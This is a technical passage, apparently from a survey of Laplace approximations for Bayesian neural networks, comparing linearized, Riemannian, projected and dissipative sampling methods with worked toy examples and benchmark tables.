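The error bars still depend somewhat on which of several equivalent weight settings training reaches. In the two-weight network, this dependence almost disappears. Centering the Gaussian at (1, 1), (2, 0.5) or (4, 0.25) gives an output of 10.0 ± 1.0 at x = 10 each time, whereas the sampled networks' outputs depended heavily on the center. In the three-weight network, the weights (1, 1, 1), (2, 0.5, 1) and (4, 0.25, 1) all compute x + 1, but the linearized standard deviations at x = −1 are 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9. Roy and colleagues call the linearized method's invariance infinitesimal because it holds for small steps from one center but not between centers.

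Stopping training early causes a smaller problem because the linear model's best weights then differ from the trained ones. The linear model's loss is convex, so a program can continue to its optimum and center the Gaussian there. If training of the two-weight network stops at (1.02, 1.02), this refinement moves the slope from 1.04 to 1.00. On the digits dataset, Immer and colleagues used variational inference for the refinement and lowered the linearized NLL from 0.250 to 0.150, still above the trained network's 0.094. The refinement requires the Jacobians of all the training data at every step, so they used it only on small problems.

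### Cost and the Gaussian process form

A network with K weights and C outputs has K × C derivatives for each input. For the 44,000-weight digit classifier, that is 440,000 numbers, which is manageable. For a classifier with 25 million weights and 1,000 classes, it is 25 billion numbers, or 100 GB in single precision, for a single image. According to Immer and colleagues, the computation for S linearized predictions, done straightforwardly, is proportional to S × K × C, compared with S × K for running the real network.

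Evaluating one sampled function requires only the product J(x)(θ − θ*), not the full Jacobian. Forward-mode differentiation computes this product with roughly as much computation as one or two extra runs of the network, whatever the number of outputs. The closed-form variance still requires a backward pass for each output. *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) is one of several attempts to make the method faster.

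The covariance matrix is the other large expense, and the linear model allows a program to bypass it. A linear model with a Gaussian prior on its weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For two inputs x and x′, its prior covariance, or kernel function, is

k(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ / α

The variance at a new input is then the prior variance minus a correction for the data. In the two-weight network, k(x, x′) = 2xx′ when α = 1. With one observation at x = 1 and noise variance 0.01, the variance at x = 10 is 200 − 20²/(2 + 0.01) = 0.995. The formula with weights gives the same value.

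The calculation inverts a matrix with one row per training example and output instead of one per weight. For 60,000 images and one output, the matrix has 3.6 billion entries, so Immer and colleagues used a subset of the images. They found that 50 images were enough to improve on the trained network and that more always helped. With 3,200 images, the Gaussian process version had the best NLL (0.555) and ECE (0.017) of their CIFAR-10 results. They attribute its calibration to using the full covariance for those images, which the Kronecker-factored version only approximates.

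Khan and colleagues point out that this kernel function is, up to the factor 1/α, the neural tangent kernel, which researchers use to study very wide networks. As the width goes to infinity, the kernel stops changing during training, so the network behaves like its linearization along the training path. The standard Laplace approximation can still fail for wide networks, because training moves each weight only slightly, while a sample from the Gaussian moves the weights by the prior's full width in every kernel direction.

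## Moving samples along curved paths: the Riemannian Laplace approximation

Linearization keeps the Gaussian's straight steps but replaces the network with a linear approximation. The Riemannian Laplace approximation of Bergamin and colleagues keeps the original network and changes how the samples move. It draws a sample from the standard Laplace Gaussian, uses it as a starting velocity, and moves the weights from θ* along a path that bends with the loss. It then runs the network with the weights at the end of the path. If samples leave the low-loss valley because the steps are straight, the curved paths should keep more of them inside.

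### The loss as a surface

For a network with two weights, we can draw the loss as a landscape, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as altitude. With K weights, the same construction gives a K-dimensional surface in a space of K + 1 dimensions, made up of the points (θ, L(θ)). A small change dθ in the weights moves a point on this surface by dθ horizontally and by ∇Lᵀdθ vertically. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the step is

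‖dθ‖² + (∇Lᵀdθ)² = dθᵀM(θ)dθ, with M(θ) = I + ∇L∇Lᵀ

M is a Riemannian metric, meaning that it assigns each point of weight space a positive definite matrix, which varies smoothly and gives the length of a small step from that point. Under M, steps along a contour of the loss keep their ordinary length, while steps uphill or downhill become longer. In the two-weight network with n = 100, the gradient at (1.1, 1.1) has length 32.7, so a step of ordinary length 0.01 keeps that length along the contour but has length 0.33 straight uphill.

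Adding up small steps gives the length of a whole curve c(t):

length = ∫ √(ċᵀM(c)ċ) dt

where ċ is the velocity. A geodesic is a curve that is the shortest route between any two of its points that lie close together, and that moves at constant speed as measured by the metric. On a globe, the geodesics are great circles. The exponential map, written Exp_θ*(v), starts at θ* with velocity v, follows the geodesic for one unit of time, and returns the point it reaches. If the metric is the same everywhere, this point is θ* + v, which is a sample from the standard Laplace approximation.

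### The equation for one sample

A geodesic on a surface accelerates only at right angles to the surface, like a bead that slides without gravity or friction. (A later method called DIMS, which the next section covers, adds friction.) The bead's position is (c, L(c)), so its acceleration is (c̈, ∇Lᵀc̈ + ċᵀHċ), where H is the Hessian at c. The direction perpendicular to the surface is (−∇L, 1). Setting the acceleration equal to a multiple of that direction and solving for c̈ gives the equation that Bergamin and colleagues use:

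c̈ = −∇L(c) × ċᵀH(c)ċ / (1 + ‖∇L(c)‖²)

The path bends downhill when the loss curves upward in the direction of travel. The gradient is zero at θ*, so every path starts out straight and bends only as it leaves the minimum.

For each sample, the program draws v from N(0, Σ), where Σ is the usual Laplace covariance, and solves the equation numerically from c(0) = θ* and ċ(0) = v until t = 1. The equation needs only the product Hċ, which automatic differentiation computes without storing the Hessian H. Bergamin and colleagues used a standard solver with an adaptive step size. The loss has to be smooth, so their networks use tanh instead of ReLU.

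Each evaluation of the equation requires a pass over the whole training set. To reduce this computation, Bergamin and colleagues also tried computing the loss along the path on a batch of B examples and multiplying it by N/B to approximate the loss on all N. They still computed the covariance Σ from the full data.

### What the comparison controls for

Bergamin and colleagues derive the distribution of the starting velocity v by expanding the loss to second order in v instead of in the weights. The metric at θ* is the identity, so the second-order term is the ordinary Hessian and v has the same covariance as in the standard Laplace approximation. The curved and straight versions therefore use the same center, Gaussian and network, and differ only in where each sample ends up.

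The construction also limits how much a sample can raise the loss. A path with starting velocity v has length ‖v‖ on the surface, and the surface's height is the loss, so the loss at the end of the path can exceed the minimum by at most ‖v‖. In the two-weight valley, the straight step from (1, 1) to (2, 0) has length 1.41 and raises the loss by 52, of which 51 comes from worse fit to the data and 1 from the penalty on large weights. The curved path with the same starting velocity can raise the loss by at most 1.41.

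*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* proves that the curved path never ends farther from θ* than the straight step does. Comparing the two therefore tests the effect of a shorter distance as well as the effect of the bend. The one-weight logistic regression described earlier shows the effect of distance alone, because a path with one weight cannot turn. A straight step of 5.2 in the negative direction is enough to reach a classifier that gets every point wrong, and nearly 10% of draws go that far. On the loss surface the same trip has length 9.6, and fewer than 1% of draws go that far. Some of the improvement in the experiments may also come from stopping closer to θ*, and raising α would produce that part too.

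### Results on small networks

Bergamin and colleagues tested the method on the networks described earlier, with and without tuning α by the evidence. The table gives test accuracy.

| Data | α | Trained network | Straight steps | Linearized | Curved paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Tuned | 86.7% | 59.5% | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| Banana | Untuned | 86.7% | 48.9% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| MNIST | Tuned | 95.0% | 88.7% | 94.9% | 96.7% |
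| MNIST | Untuned | 95.0% | 8.1% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Tuned | 79.9% | 74.9% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Untuned | 79.9% | 10.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

The untuned results are the best evidence for the diagnosis. On MNIST, velocities drawn from the same Gaussian gave 8.1% accuracy along straight lines and 96.2% along curved paths. The Gaussian's width was therefore not enough by itself to ruin the samples, and the curved-path samples worked in the real network without linearization.

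The curved paths also gave a lower NLL than linearization on all six UCI datasets:

| Dataset | Trained network | Linearized, α tuned | Curved paths, α tuned | Curved paths, α untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Glass | 2.08 | 1.37 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Ionosphere | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Waveform | 1.08 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Australian | 1.31 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
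| Breast cancer | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is a harder test than NLL for these overconfident networks. With a tuned α, the curved paths also beat the trained network's accuracy on all six datasets, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. They depend much less on α than linearization does. Without tuning, accuracy on the vehicle data fell to 44.9% with linearization but was 82.1% with the curved paths.

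It is less clear why the samples should be more accurate than the network they started from. One possible reason is that averaging several networks often improves accuracy. Another is that training may have stopped short of the minimum, which is plausible for an image classifier with only 80% accuracy. The equation pushes the weights downhill wherever the loss curves upward along the path, so a path that starts above the minimum can end at a lower loss than θ*. If that happened, part of the gain comes from extra training rather than better uncertainty estimates.

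Curved paths were usually better for recognizing unfamiliar inputs too. With a tuned α, curved paths on the MNIST network separated digits from clothes with an AUROC of 0.917, against 0.854 for the linearized network and 0.777 for the trained network alone. The exception was the Fashion-MNIST network without a tuned α, where linearization separated clothes from handwritten letters with an AUROC of 0.907, against 0.794 for curved paths.

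Bergamin and colleagues also combined the two remedies by solving the path equation on the linearized network's loss. On the banana data, this predicted worse than plain linearization, with an NLL of 0.42 against 0.33 when α was tuned and 0.88 against 0.40 when it was not. They suspect that the linearized loss keeps the samples too close to θ*, which fits the argument about early stopping. For regression, the linearized loss is exactly quadratic and straight steps are already correct, so curved paths can only shorten them. Using a different batch of data for each path reduced this effect and lowered the banana NLL to 0.30 with a tuned α.

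### The solver's cost

Bergamin and colleagues kept their image classifier small (about 1,800 weights) because the solver needs more steps as the number of weights grows. They identify the computation required to solve the equation as the method's main drawback.

Yu and colleagues measured the computation needed per sample on a regression network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons, which has 31 weights. One sample took an average of 6,678 evaluations of the equation and 34 seconds on two processor cores. Each evaluation needs a gradient and a Hessian-vector product, which together take about as long as three gradients. One sample therefore used roughly as much computation as the 20,000 epochs that trained the network. With that computation, a user could instead train a second network from scratch and average the two networks' predictions.

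Computing each path on a batch of the training data saves time and lowers accuracy only slightly. With 1,000 of the 5,000 training images per path, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 95.7% on MNIST and from 83.3% to 81.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Both results are still better than the trained network's.

### Draws that fall short

Yu and colleagues found a more basic fault: the method is wrong even when the posterior is exactly Gaussian, where straight steps are exactly right. A geodesic keeps its speed constant as measured by the metric, so

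‖ċ‖² + (∇Lᵀċ)² = ‖v‖²

at every moment. At θ* the gradient is zero and the weights move at the full speed ‖v‖. Anywhere the path climbs or descends, the second term takes up part of the total and the weights move more slowly. The path has only one unit of time, so it ends too close to θ*.

In one dimension, with a posterior of mean zero and variance one, the loss is x²/2 and its gradient is x. The equation becomes ẋ√(1 + x²) = v. Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the end point x:

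½(x√(1 + x²) + arsinh x) = v

A path with initial velocity 1 ends at x = 0.89 and one with initial velocity 2 ends at x = 1.53, while the correct end points are 1 and 2. The distribution of end points is therefore too narrow, and the error is largest in the tails.

More data makes this worse. Suppose we estimate the mean of a Gaussian with known variance 1, so the posterior's standard deviation σ is 1/√n. The table gives the end points as multiples of σ.

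| Observations | σ | Velocity of 1σ ends at | Velocity of 2σ ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89σ | 1.53σ |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.42σ | 0.61σ |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.14σ | 0.20σ |

As σ shrinks, the loss rises more steeply relative to the length of the step, and almost all of the path goes uphill. The standard Laplace approximation is exact here for every n. Yu and colleagues therefore describe the Riemannian version as biased even with infinite data.

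The samples also fall further short as the number of weights grows. With K independent weights of variance one, the paths are straight lines through θ*, and the same formula gives the distance traveled. A typical draw has length √K, so with 10 weights the sample should end 3.2 from θ* but ends at 2.1. With 1,000 weights it should end at 31.6 but ends at 7.7, and the loss rises by about 30 when it should rise by 500.

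Logistic regression provides a test on real data where the loss is convex and has no bent valley to follow. Yu and colleagues fitted models with 3 to 25 weights to five datasets of 250 to 1,000 points. They compared each approximation with 20,000 samples from the No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and measured the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Curved paths produced samples farther from the reference than straight steps did on all five datasets, whether or not the inputs were put on a common scale. On the smallest dataset with scaled inputs, the distance was 0.24 for curved paths and 0.11 for straight steps.

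The metric also adds a squared distance in weight space to a squared change in loss, and nothing determines their relative scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that a factor in front of ∇L∇Lᵀ could reduce the bias, but they consider the choice of that factor an open problem. Scale affected the results of their regression experiment, where the curved paths gave wider predictions than NUTS on the original data and narrower ones after they standardized the data.

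### Repairing the velocity

One of the two repairs that Yu and colleagues propose keeps the metric and corrects the starting velocity. It uses the logarithmic map, the inverse of the exponential map, to find the velocity needed to reach a given point. The program draws a point from the standard Gaussian, finds the velocity that would reach it if the loss were quadratic, and then follows the path with that starting velocity on the real loss. In the one-dimensional example, draws of 1 and 2 become velocities of 1.15 and 2.96, and the paths end at 1 and 2 as intended.

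The correction cancels the bias exactly for a Gaussian posterior, but this isn't guaranteed for other posteriors, because the real loss slows the path by a different amount than the quadratic one does. On logistic regression with scaled inputs, the correction reduced the distance to the reference on two datasets and increased it on three, in one case from 0.65 to 1.15. Finding the velocity also requires solving the path equation with both ends fixed, which is usually harder than solving it forward.

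### Measuring steps by their effect on predictions

The other repair replaces the metric. Yu and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix plus the curvature of the prior:

G(θ) = Σₙ Jₙ(θ)ᵀΛₙ(θ)Jₙ(θ) + αI

This metric is the GGN plus the prior precision. The standard Laplace approximation computes it once, at θ*, while the Riemannian version recomputes it at every point along the path. The length of a step depends on how much the step changes the predictions on the training inputs and, to a lesser extent, on how far it moves the weights.

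If the network is linear in its weights and the noise is Gaussian, G is the same everywhere, so the geodesics are straight lines and the method reduces to the standard Laplace approximation, which is exact in that case. Yu and colleagues also prove that the method is exact in the limit of infinite data for identifiable models whose posterior becomes Gaussian and whose likelihood belongs to a broad class that includes the exponential family. In both cases the method avoids the bias of the loss-surface metric, but most neural networks are not identifiable, so the second result does not apply to them.

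The two-weight network falls outside it too, but the metric still works well in its valley. With n = 100 and α = 1, the squared length of a step is 100 times the squared change in the slope θ₁θ₂, plus the squared change in the weights. A draw of one standard deviation along the valley has length 1. Changing the slope from 1 to 0.5, as the straight step does, would take a length of at least 5, so a path of length 1 cannot leave the valley this way. The sampled slopes are about 1.00 ± 0.10, which matches the exact posterior. The loss rises by about 1.3 on average, compared with 0.9 under the exact posterior and 38.9 for straight steps drawn from the same Gaussian.

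Yu and colleagues proved a stronger result for posteriors that are smooth distortions of a Gaussian. With a suitable prior, the Fisher version is exact for these even with little data, provided that the paths start from the Hausdorff MAP, the point where the posterior density divided by √det G is highest. This point can differ from the MAP estimate and, unlike it, does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the model.

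They tested the starting point on a curved two-dimensional posterior, which they call the banana distribution (unrelated to the banana dataset). It comes from 100 noisy observations of θ₁ + θ₂², so the weights that fit the data well lie along a parabola, and the posterior has one peak on each side of the parabola's tip. The Hausdorff MAP is at the tip. The table gives the Wasserstein distance to the NUTS samples.

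| Starting point | Straight steps | Loss-surface metric | Same, velocity corrected | Fisher metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 1.43 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Hausdorff MAP | 1.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Every kind of curved path helped, but starting at one of the two peaks reduced accuracy more than choosing the worse metric did. Finding the Hausdorff MAP is much harder in a real network, because each trial point requires computing the determinant of a K × K matrix.

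Their regression experiment used the 31-weight network and started from the ordinary MAP estimate. In one version the training data covered the whole input range, and the other omitted a stretch in the middle.

| Method | NLL, full data | NLL, with gap | Evaluations per sample | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight steps | 3.02 | 3.17 | – | – |
| Loss-surface metric | 0.19 | 1.03 | 6,678 | 34 |
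| Same, velocity corrected | 0.20 | 1.12 | 6,675 | 38 |
| Fisher metric | 0.12 | 1.06 | 243 | 0.8 |
| NUTS reference | 0.13 | 0.87 | – | – |

The last two columns are for the full data. All the curved versions did far better than straight steps, which supports the diagnosis even with the biased metric. On the full data, the Fisher version was nearly indistinguishable from NUTS. With the gap, none of the curved versions matched the reference, and the Fisher version had no advantage over the original. After standardization, the order with the gap reversed, with an NLL of 0.60 for the loss-surface metric, 0.68 for NUTS and 0.81 for the Fisher metric. The evidence for the Fisher metric is therefore stronger on accuracy near the data than on uncertainty away from it.

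The Fisher version is also more stable. Both versions that use the loss-surface metric occasionally produced extremely bad samples, enough to shift the average prediction. The Fisher version produced only two mild outliers, both in one of ten runs. Its paths are smoother, so the solver takes fewer steps. On logistic regression with unscaled inputs, the difference was as large as 18 evaluations against more than 18,000.

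However, each evaluation requires solving a system of K linear equations, and that work grows as K³. The Fisher version could still be faster than the original for networks of up to about 1,000 weights. For the 44,000-weight digit classifier, a single evaluation would take tens of trillions of arithmetic operations, and each sample needs dozens or hundreds of evaluations. Yu and colleagues suggest approximating the Fisher matrix to reduce computation, for example with KFAC, but did not test this. They recommend their own metric for small and medium problems and the one used by Bergamin and colleagues for large networks, despite its bias.

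### Any distribution is within reach

Samples drawn with a metric that improves on straight steps might still fit the true posterior poorly. However, Da Costa, Mucsányi and Hennig (2025) proved in *Geometric Gaussian Approximations of Probability Distributions* that for every probability distribution with a smooth density that is nowhere zero, some metric turns Gaussian velocities into exact samples.

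They first show that a more familiar technique, fitting a Gaussian in new coordinates and mapping the samples back, is a special case of following geodesics. Any such change of coordinates corresponds to a metric. For example, where both weights are positive, the logarithmic coordinates that straightened the two-weight valley correspond to the diagonal metric with entries 1/θ₁² and 1/θ₂². Its geodesic from (1, 1) with velocity (1, −1) ends at (e, 1/e), or about (2.72, 0.37), where the slope θ₁θ₂ is still 1, while the straight step ends at (2, 0), where the slope is 0.

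The remaining step is to find coordinates in which an arbitrary distribution becomes a Gaussian. Da Costa and colleagues use the Rosenblatt transformation, which replaces the first weight by its cumulative probability, the second by its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. This turns the distribution into a uniform one on a cube. Applying the inverse of the same transformation for a Gaussian then turns the uniform distribution into that Gaussian.

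This proves that an exact change of coordinates exists but doesn't give a practical way to compute it. The cumulative probabilities are integrals over the posterior, and anyone who could compute them could sample from the posterior directly. Da Costa and colleagues also show that, in general, no single change of coordinates is exact for a whole family of distributions, so users can't expect to reuse one good map for every dataset.

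The result confirms Bergamin and colleagues' argument that a Gaussian is flexible enough if its samples move along the right paths. The hard part is finding a metric that follows the posterior and takes little compute to evaluate. The loss-surface metric is quick to evaluate but biased. The Fisher metric follows the posterior better but takes too much compute for networks of ordinary size.

### A trial on image generators

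*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), which proved the distance bound above, also applies the loss-surface metric to memorisation in image generators. A generator trained on few examples tends to reproduce them, and the researchers asked whether small changes to its weights would stop this without ruining the images.

They first tested a one-dimensional generator, which turns random noise into numbers. They trained it on only two points, −1.5 and 1.5, although the target distribution was a mixture of two Gaussians centered there, and it memorized the points. They then drew 1,000 sets of weights with straight steps and 1,000 with curved paths. The straight steps reduced memorization the most but moved the output farther from the true mixture than the curved paths did. The valley picture predicts this, since a generator that no longer fits the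 data also stops reproducing its training points.

The larger test used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model was trained on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, because a version trained on the full dataset showed no memorization. To keep the computation feasible, only the weights of the first layer were varied, and both the Gaussian and the loss surface were built from a batch of 64 images. A generated image counted as memorized if it was much closer to one training image than to the ten next-nearest training images. Each of ten sampled sets of weights was then used to generate 100 images.

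About 90% of the original model's images were memorized. Steps along both straight and curved paths lowered that share, and with larger steps the curved paths lowered it more. This surprised the researchers, who expected curved paths to change the images less because they stay closer to the original weights. They attribute the result to the numerical solver. The reduction also seems to come from noise added to the pixels, so the images still showed the same content as the training images.

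In other tests on the same model, a straight step along the steepest direction of the loss led to meaningless images, while the curved path kept image quality high. But the curved path also made the generator collapse toward a few images, and three different noise inputs produced the same deer. Simpler solvers with a fixed step size produced only colorful noise, and some large starting velocities took so long to solve that the researchers discarded them. The discarded draws travel farthest from the trained weights, so the remaining samples understate how widely the Gaussian spreads.

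## Keeping samples on weights that fit the data

Linearization and curved paths both start from a draw of the full Laplace Gaussian. Several newer methods change the draw so that a sample can move only in ways that preserve the training fit. These methods provide a stricter test of whether the Gaussian fails because straight steps leave a curved low-loss valley. If it does, samples that stay in the valley should predict well in the original, non-linearized network without a large prior precision.

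### Recomputing the GGN after every small step

A standard Laplace sample is one long step, and its direction and length depend on the GGN at θ*. Roy and colleagues replace it with a random walk of many short steps and recompute the GGN, G, at each new position:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + √h (G(θₜ)⁺)^½ ε

Here ε is standard normal noise and h is each step's share of the total variance. G⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the positive eigenvalues of G and leaves the zero eigenvalues at zero, so the walk never moves in a kernel direction. Roy and colleagues call this process Laplace diffusion and treat linearized Laplace as its one-step version. The kernel part of a step does not change a linearized network's outputs on the training data.

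In the two-weight network, every step from (1, 1) goes straight across the valley. The sampled slopes are 1.00 ± 0.10, as in the exact posterior, but the samples never move along the valley. The table compares the real network's test accuracy under Laplace diffusion with the earlier results from the same study.

| Data | Trained | Sampled | Linearized | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
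| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

The sampled networks now fit about as well as the trained one, but the method both recomputes the GGN and removes all variance in the kernel directions. In the two-weight network, removing that variance is enough, because a single straight step across the valley also gives a slope of 1.00 ± 0.10. The main comparison doesn't include a single step restricted to the same directions, so it can't show how much the recomputation adds.

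Removing the kernel variance also removes most of the uncertainty about new inputs. In the three-weight network θ₁θ₂x + θ₃, with one observation at x = 1, Laplace diffusion gives the output at x = −1 a standard deviation of about 0.03, while the exact posterior gives 1.7. Consistent with this, Laplace diffusion separated clothes from digits in the benchmark with an AUROC of 0.909, against 0.907 for the trained network. For CIFAR-10, its AUROCs on the two unfamiliar datasets were 0.85 and 0.86, slightly below the trained network's.

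A walk that takes only kernel steps would keep that uncertainty, but even with small steps it drifts off a curved valley floor. In the two-weight network, a step of length s along the floor multiplies the slope by 1 − s²/‖θ‖². Steps in either direction therefore shrink the slope, and the reductions accumulate. One step with a variance of 1 gives slopes of 0.50 ± 0.71. A hundred steps with the same total variance remove most of the scatter but end at a slope of about 0.65, more than three standard deviations below the slope that fits the data.

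The full equation for such a walk contains a correction term that depends on how the metric changes from point to point. In this network, the term pushes each step back toward the floor. Roy and colleagues drop it because it takes too much computation, and cite a proof that the resulting error is bounded.

### Moving only where the training outputs stay fixed

Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, make the opposite choice. Their projected posterior has variance 1/α in every kernel direction and none in the others:

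q(θ) = N(θ*, Q/α)

where Q projects onto the kernel of the GGN. For a linear model whose training data contain no noise, this is the correct covariance, because the data then fix the image directions exactly and reveal nothing about the rest. The best α by the evidence is the rank of the GGN divided by ‖θ*‖². (The formula in the paper is the reciprocal of this, which is the best prior variance.)

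With a linearized network, every sample gives the trained network's output on every training input. In the three-weight network with α = 1, the linearized outputs are 2 ± 0 at x = 1 and 0 ± 1.6 at x = −1. The guarantee does not extend to the real network, which gives 1.7 ± 0.75 at x = 1 with the same samples. This is exactly as bad as the standard Laplace approximation, because the projection keeps all of the kernel variance.

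The projection matrix has K² entries, too many to store for a large network. Miani and colleagues avoid storing it by using alternating projections, John von Neumann's method for finding the point in an intersection of subspaces that is nearest to a given point. A direction is in the kernel for the whole dataset only if it is in the kernel for every batch. The program draws random noise, removes the part that changes the first batch's outputs, then the part that changes the second batch's, and so on. Later removals partly undo earlier ones, so it cycles through the batches repeatedly.

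Suppose the three-weight network has a second observation at x = −1. The output gradients are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the only remaining kernel direction is (1, −1, 0). Starting from (1, 0, 0), one cycle gives (0.444, −0.556, −0.111) and a second gives (0.494, −0.506, −0.012). The exact projection is (0.5, −0.5, 0), and the error shrinks ninefold with each cycle. Convergence is slower when different batches have nearly parallel gradients. Each cycle takes about as much computation as one epoch of training, and every new sample needs its own cycles.

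The method also stores one small inverse matrix per batch. With a million images and 1,000 classes, these matrices would hold a trillion numbers even with one image per batch. For such cases, Miani and colleagues use a looser constraint that preserves each image's loss instead of all its outputs, again to first order. This cuts the constraints per image from 1,000 to one.

The looser version is also the only one sure to leave a kernel at this scale. Their largest network is a vision transformer with 28 million weights, trained on about a million ImageNet images. The network's outputs on these images could impose up to a billion constraints, which might leave no free direction, but the losses impose only about a million.

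The results differ greatly between the two versions. The table gives test results for the trained network and both projections.

| Data | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, outputs fixed | Accuracy, losses fixed | NLL, trained | NLL, outputs fixed | NLL, losses fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7% | 97.7% | 94.9% | 0.080 | 0.080 | 1.225 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.7% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.529 |
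| CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 85.5% | 0.422 | 0.422 | 2.643 |
| House numbers | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.191 |

Holding the outputs fixed left the predictions on familiar images unchanged and improved the detection of unfamiliar ones. The AUROC for detection was higher than the trained network's in nine of ten comparisons and equal in the tenth. The largest gain was for the Fashion-MNIST network, where the AUROC for separating clothes from Japanese characters rose from 0.664 to 0.867. Laplace diffusion showed no such gain, which suggests that the useful uncertainty is in the kernel directions.

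Holding only the losses fixed gave much worse predictions on three of the four datasets. Miani and colleagues say it improved calibration, but their MNIST figures contradict this. Average confidence fell to 81.3% while accuracy was 94.9%, so the usual ECE would be at least 0.136, whereas the trained network's confidence was within half a point of its accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss version lowered the ECE from 0.136 to 0.107, but it also lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 71.6% and raised the NLL from 1.358 to 1.427.

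Setting the variance to zero in every image direction also removes it from directions with tiny positive eigenvalues, where linearized Laplace keeps almost the full prior variance. Miani and colleagues prove that the covariances of the projected posterior and linearized Laplace differ by at most 1/(τ + α), where τ is the smallest positive eigenvalue. When τ is far below α, as it probably is in a real network, this bound is almost as large as the kernel variance.

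### Learning the two variances

*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian that keeps some variance in both the kernel and the image directions, with one value for each. Variational training learns both values along with the center. The training objective rewards sampled networks for fitting the data and penalizes the Gaussian for its distance from the prior. Because the samples go through the real network during training, a kernel variance that ruins the fit lowers the objective. In a CIFAR-10 test, IVON, which learns a separate variance for each weight, ended up with almost the same variance for all of them. Fadel and colleagues take this as a sign that IVON's posterior is inaccurate.

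For the two-weight network with n = 100, a kernel variance of about 0.09 optimizes this objective, compared with 1 in the GGN Gaussian and 0.43 in the exact posterior. At 0.09, the samples fit well because they don't go far along the valley. The same objective gives the three-weight network a kernel variance of about 0.13 and shrinks the spread at x = −1 to roughly 0.6, about a third of the correct value. VIKING therefore gives a better width than the evidence does, but a single ellipsoid still involves a trade-off between fit and uncertainty. Fadel and colleagues report state-of-the-art results across many models and datasets.

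### Particles that settle on the valley floor

Another approach lets samples travel a long way and then makes them return to weights that fit. The Dissipative Minima Sampler (DIMS) of Jacobsen and colleagues starts from the geodesic equation of the previous section, which describes a bead sliding freely on the loss surface, and adds gravity and friction:

θ̈ = −(θ̇ᵀHθ̇ + κ) ∇L / (1 + ‖∇L‖²) − η θ̇

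The constant κ sets the strength of gravity, which pulls the bead downhill. The friction η is proportional to the bead's speed on the surface, with a constant η₀ that the user chooses. As in the Riemannian method, the starting velocity comes from the Laplace Gaussian. Friction removes energy until the bead rests at a minimum, whereas a free bead has to stop at an arbitrary time, wherever it is.

The proof that the bead comes to rest assumes that its starting energy confines it to a bounded region. In the two-weight network, this assumption conflicts with the aim of sampling a whole valley. If L includes the weight penalty, the region is bounded, but the only minima are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so every sample ends at one of two equivalent networks. If L leaves out the penalty, the minima form the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1.01, which extends to infinity, so the region is unbounded.

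On a flat valley floor, this kind of friction slows the bead but never stops it. With η₀ = 0.1 and a starting speed of 1, the bead travels about 30 units by time 100 and about 60 by time 1,000. Jacobsen and colleagues recommend the smallest friction that the computing budget allows, so the budget partly determines how uncertain the model appears to be. In a posterior, the prior determines the spread along the valley instead.

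The following results are for their LeNets with 44,000 weights.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST NLL | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 99.1% | 0.10 | 88.8% | 0.48 |
| Straight steps | 56.4% | 11.5 | 14.7% | 53.5 |
| Linearized | 86.0% | 2.61 | 38.5% | 11.6 |
| Curved paths | 95.3% | 0.61 | 76.7% | 9.21 |
| DIMS | 95.0% | 0.27 | 81.4% | 1.44 |

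DIMS draws its starting velocities from the same kind of Gaussian as the straight steps, so this is good evidence that the endpoints of the steps cause the failure. It also had the highest AUROC of the four sampling methods in all six tests with unfamiliar images. But its samples were 4 to 7 points less accurate than the trained network, although they are supposed to fit the training data equally well. A good sample therefore has to fit the training data, but that isn't enough. Many different functions fit it, and ordinary training apparently finds one that predicts new images better than most of those DIMS reaches.

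The friction constant needed little tuning. With a single default value, DIMS had a lower NLL than curved paths on four of the six small UCI datasets.

*Walking on the Fiber* uses ordinary gradient descent instead of a differential equation. Its method, MetricBNN, starts several particles at θ* and gives each a fixed random direction. Each particle repeatedly takes a small step in its direction, followed by a few gradient steps that bring it back toward low loss. In the regression test, ten particles took 100 steps of length 0.1, each followed by ten gradient steps.

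With the same settings in the two-weight network, the gradient steps would remove about 90% of any movement across the valley but only about 2% of the movement along it. The particles would stay near the valley floor, and the length and number of the steps would determine how far they go.

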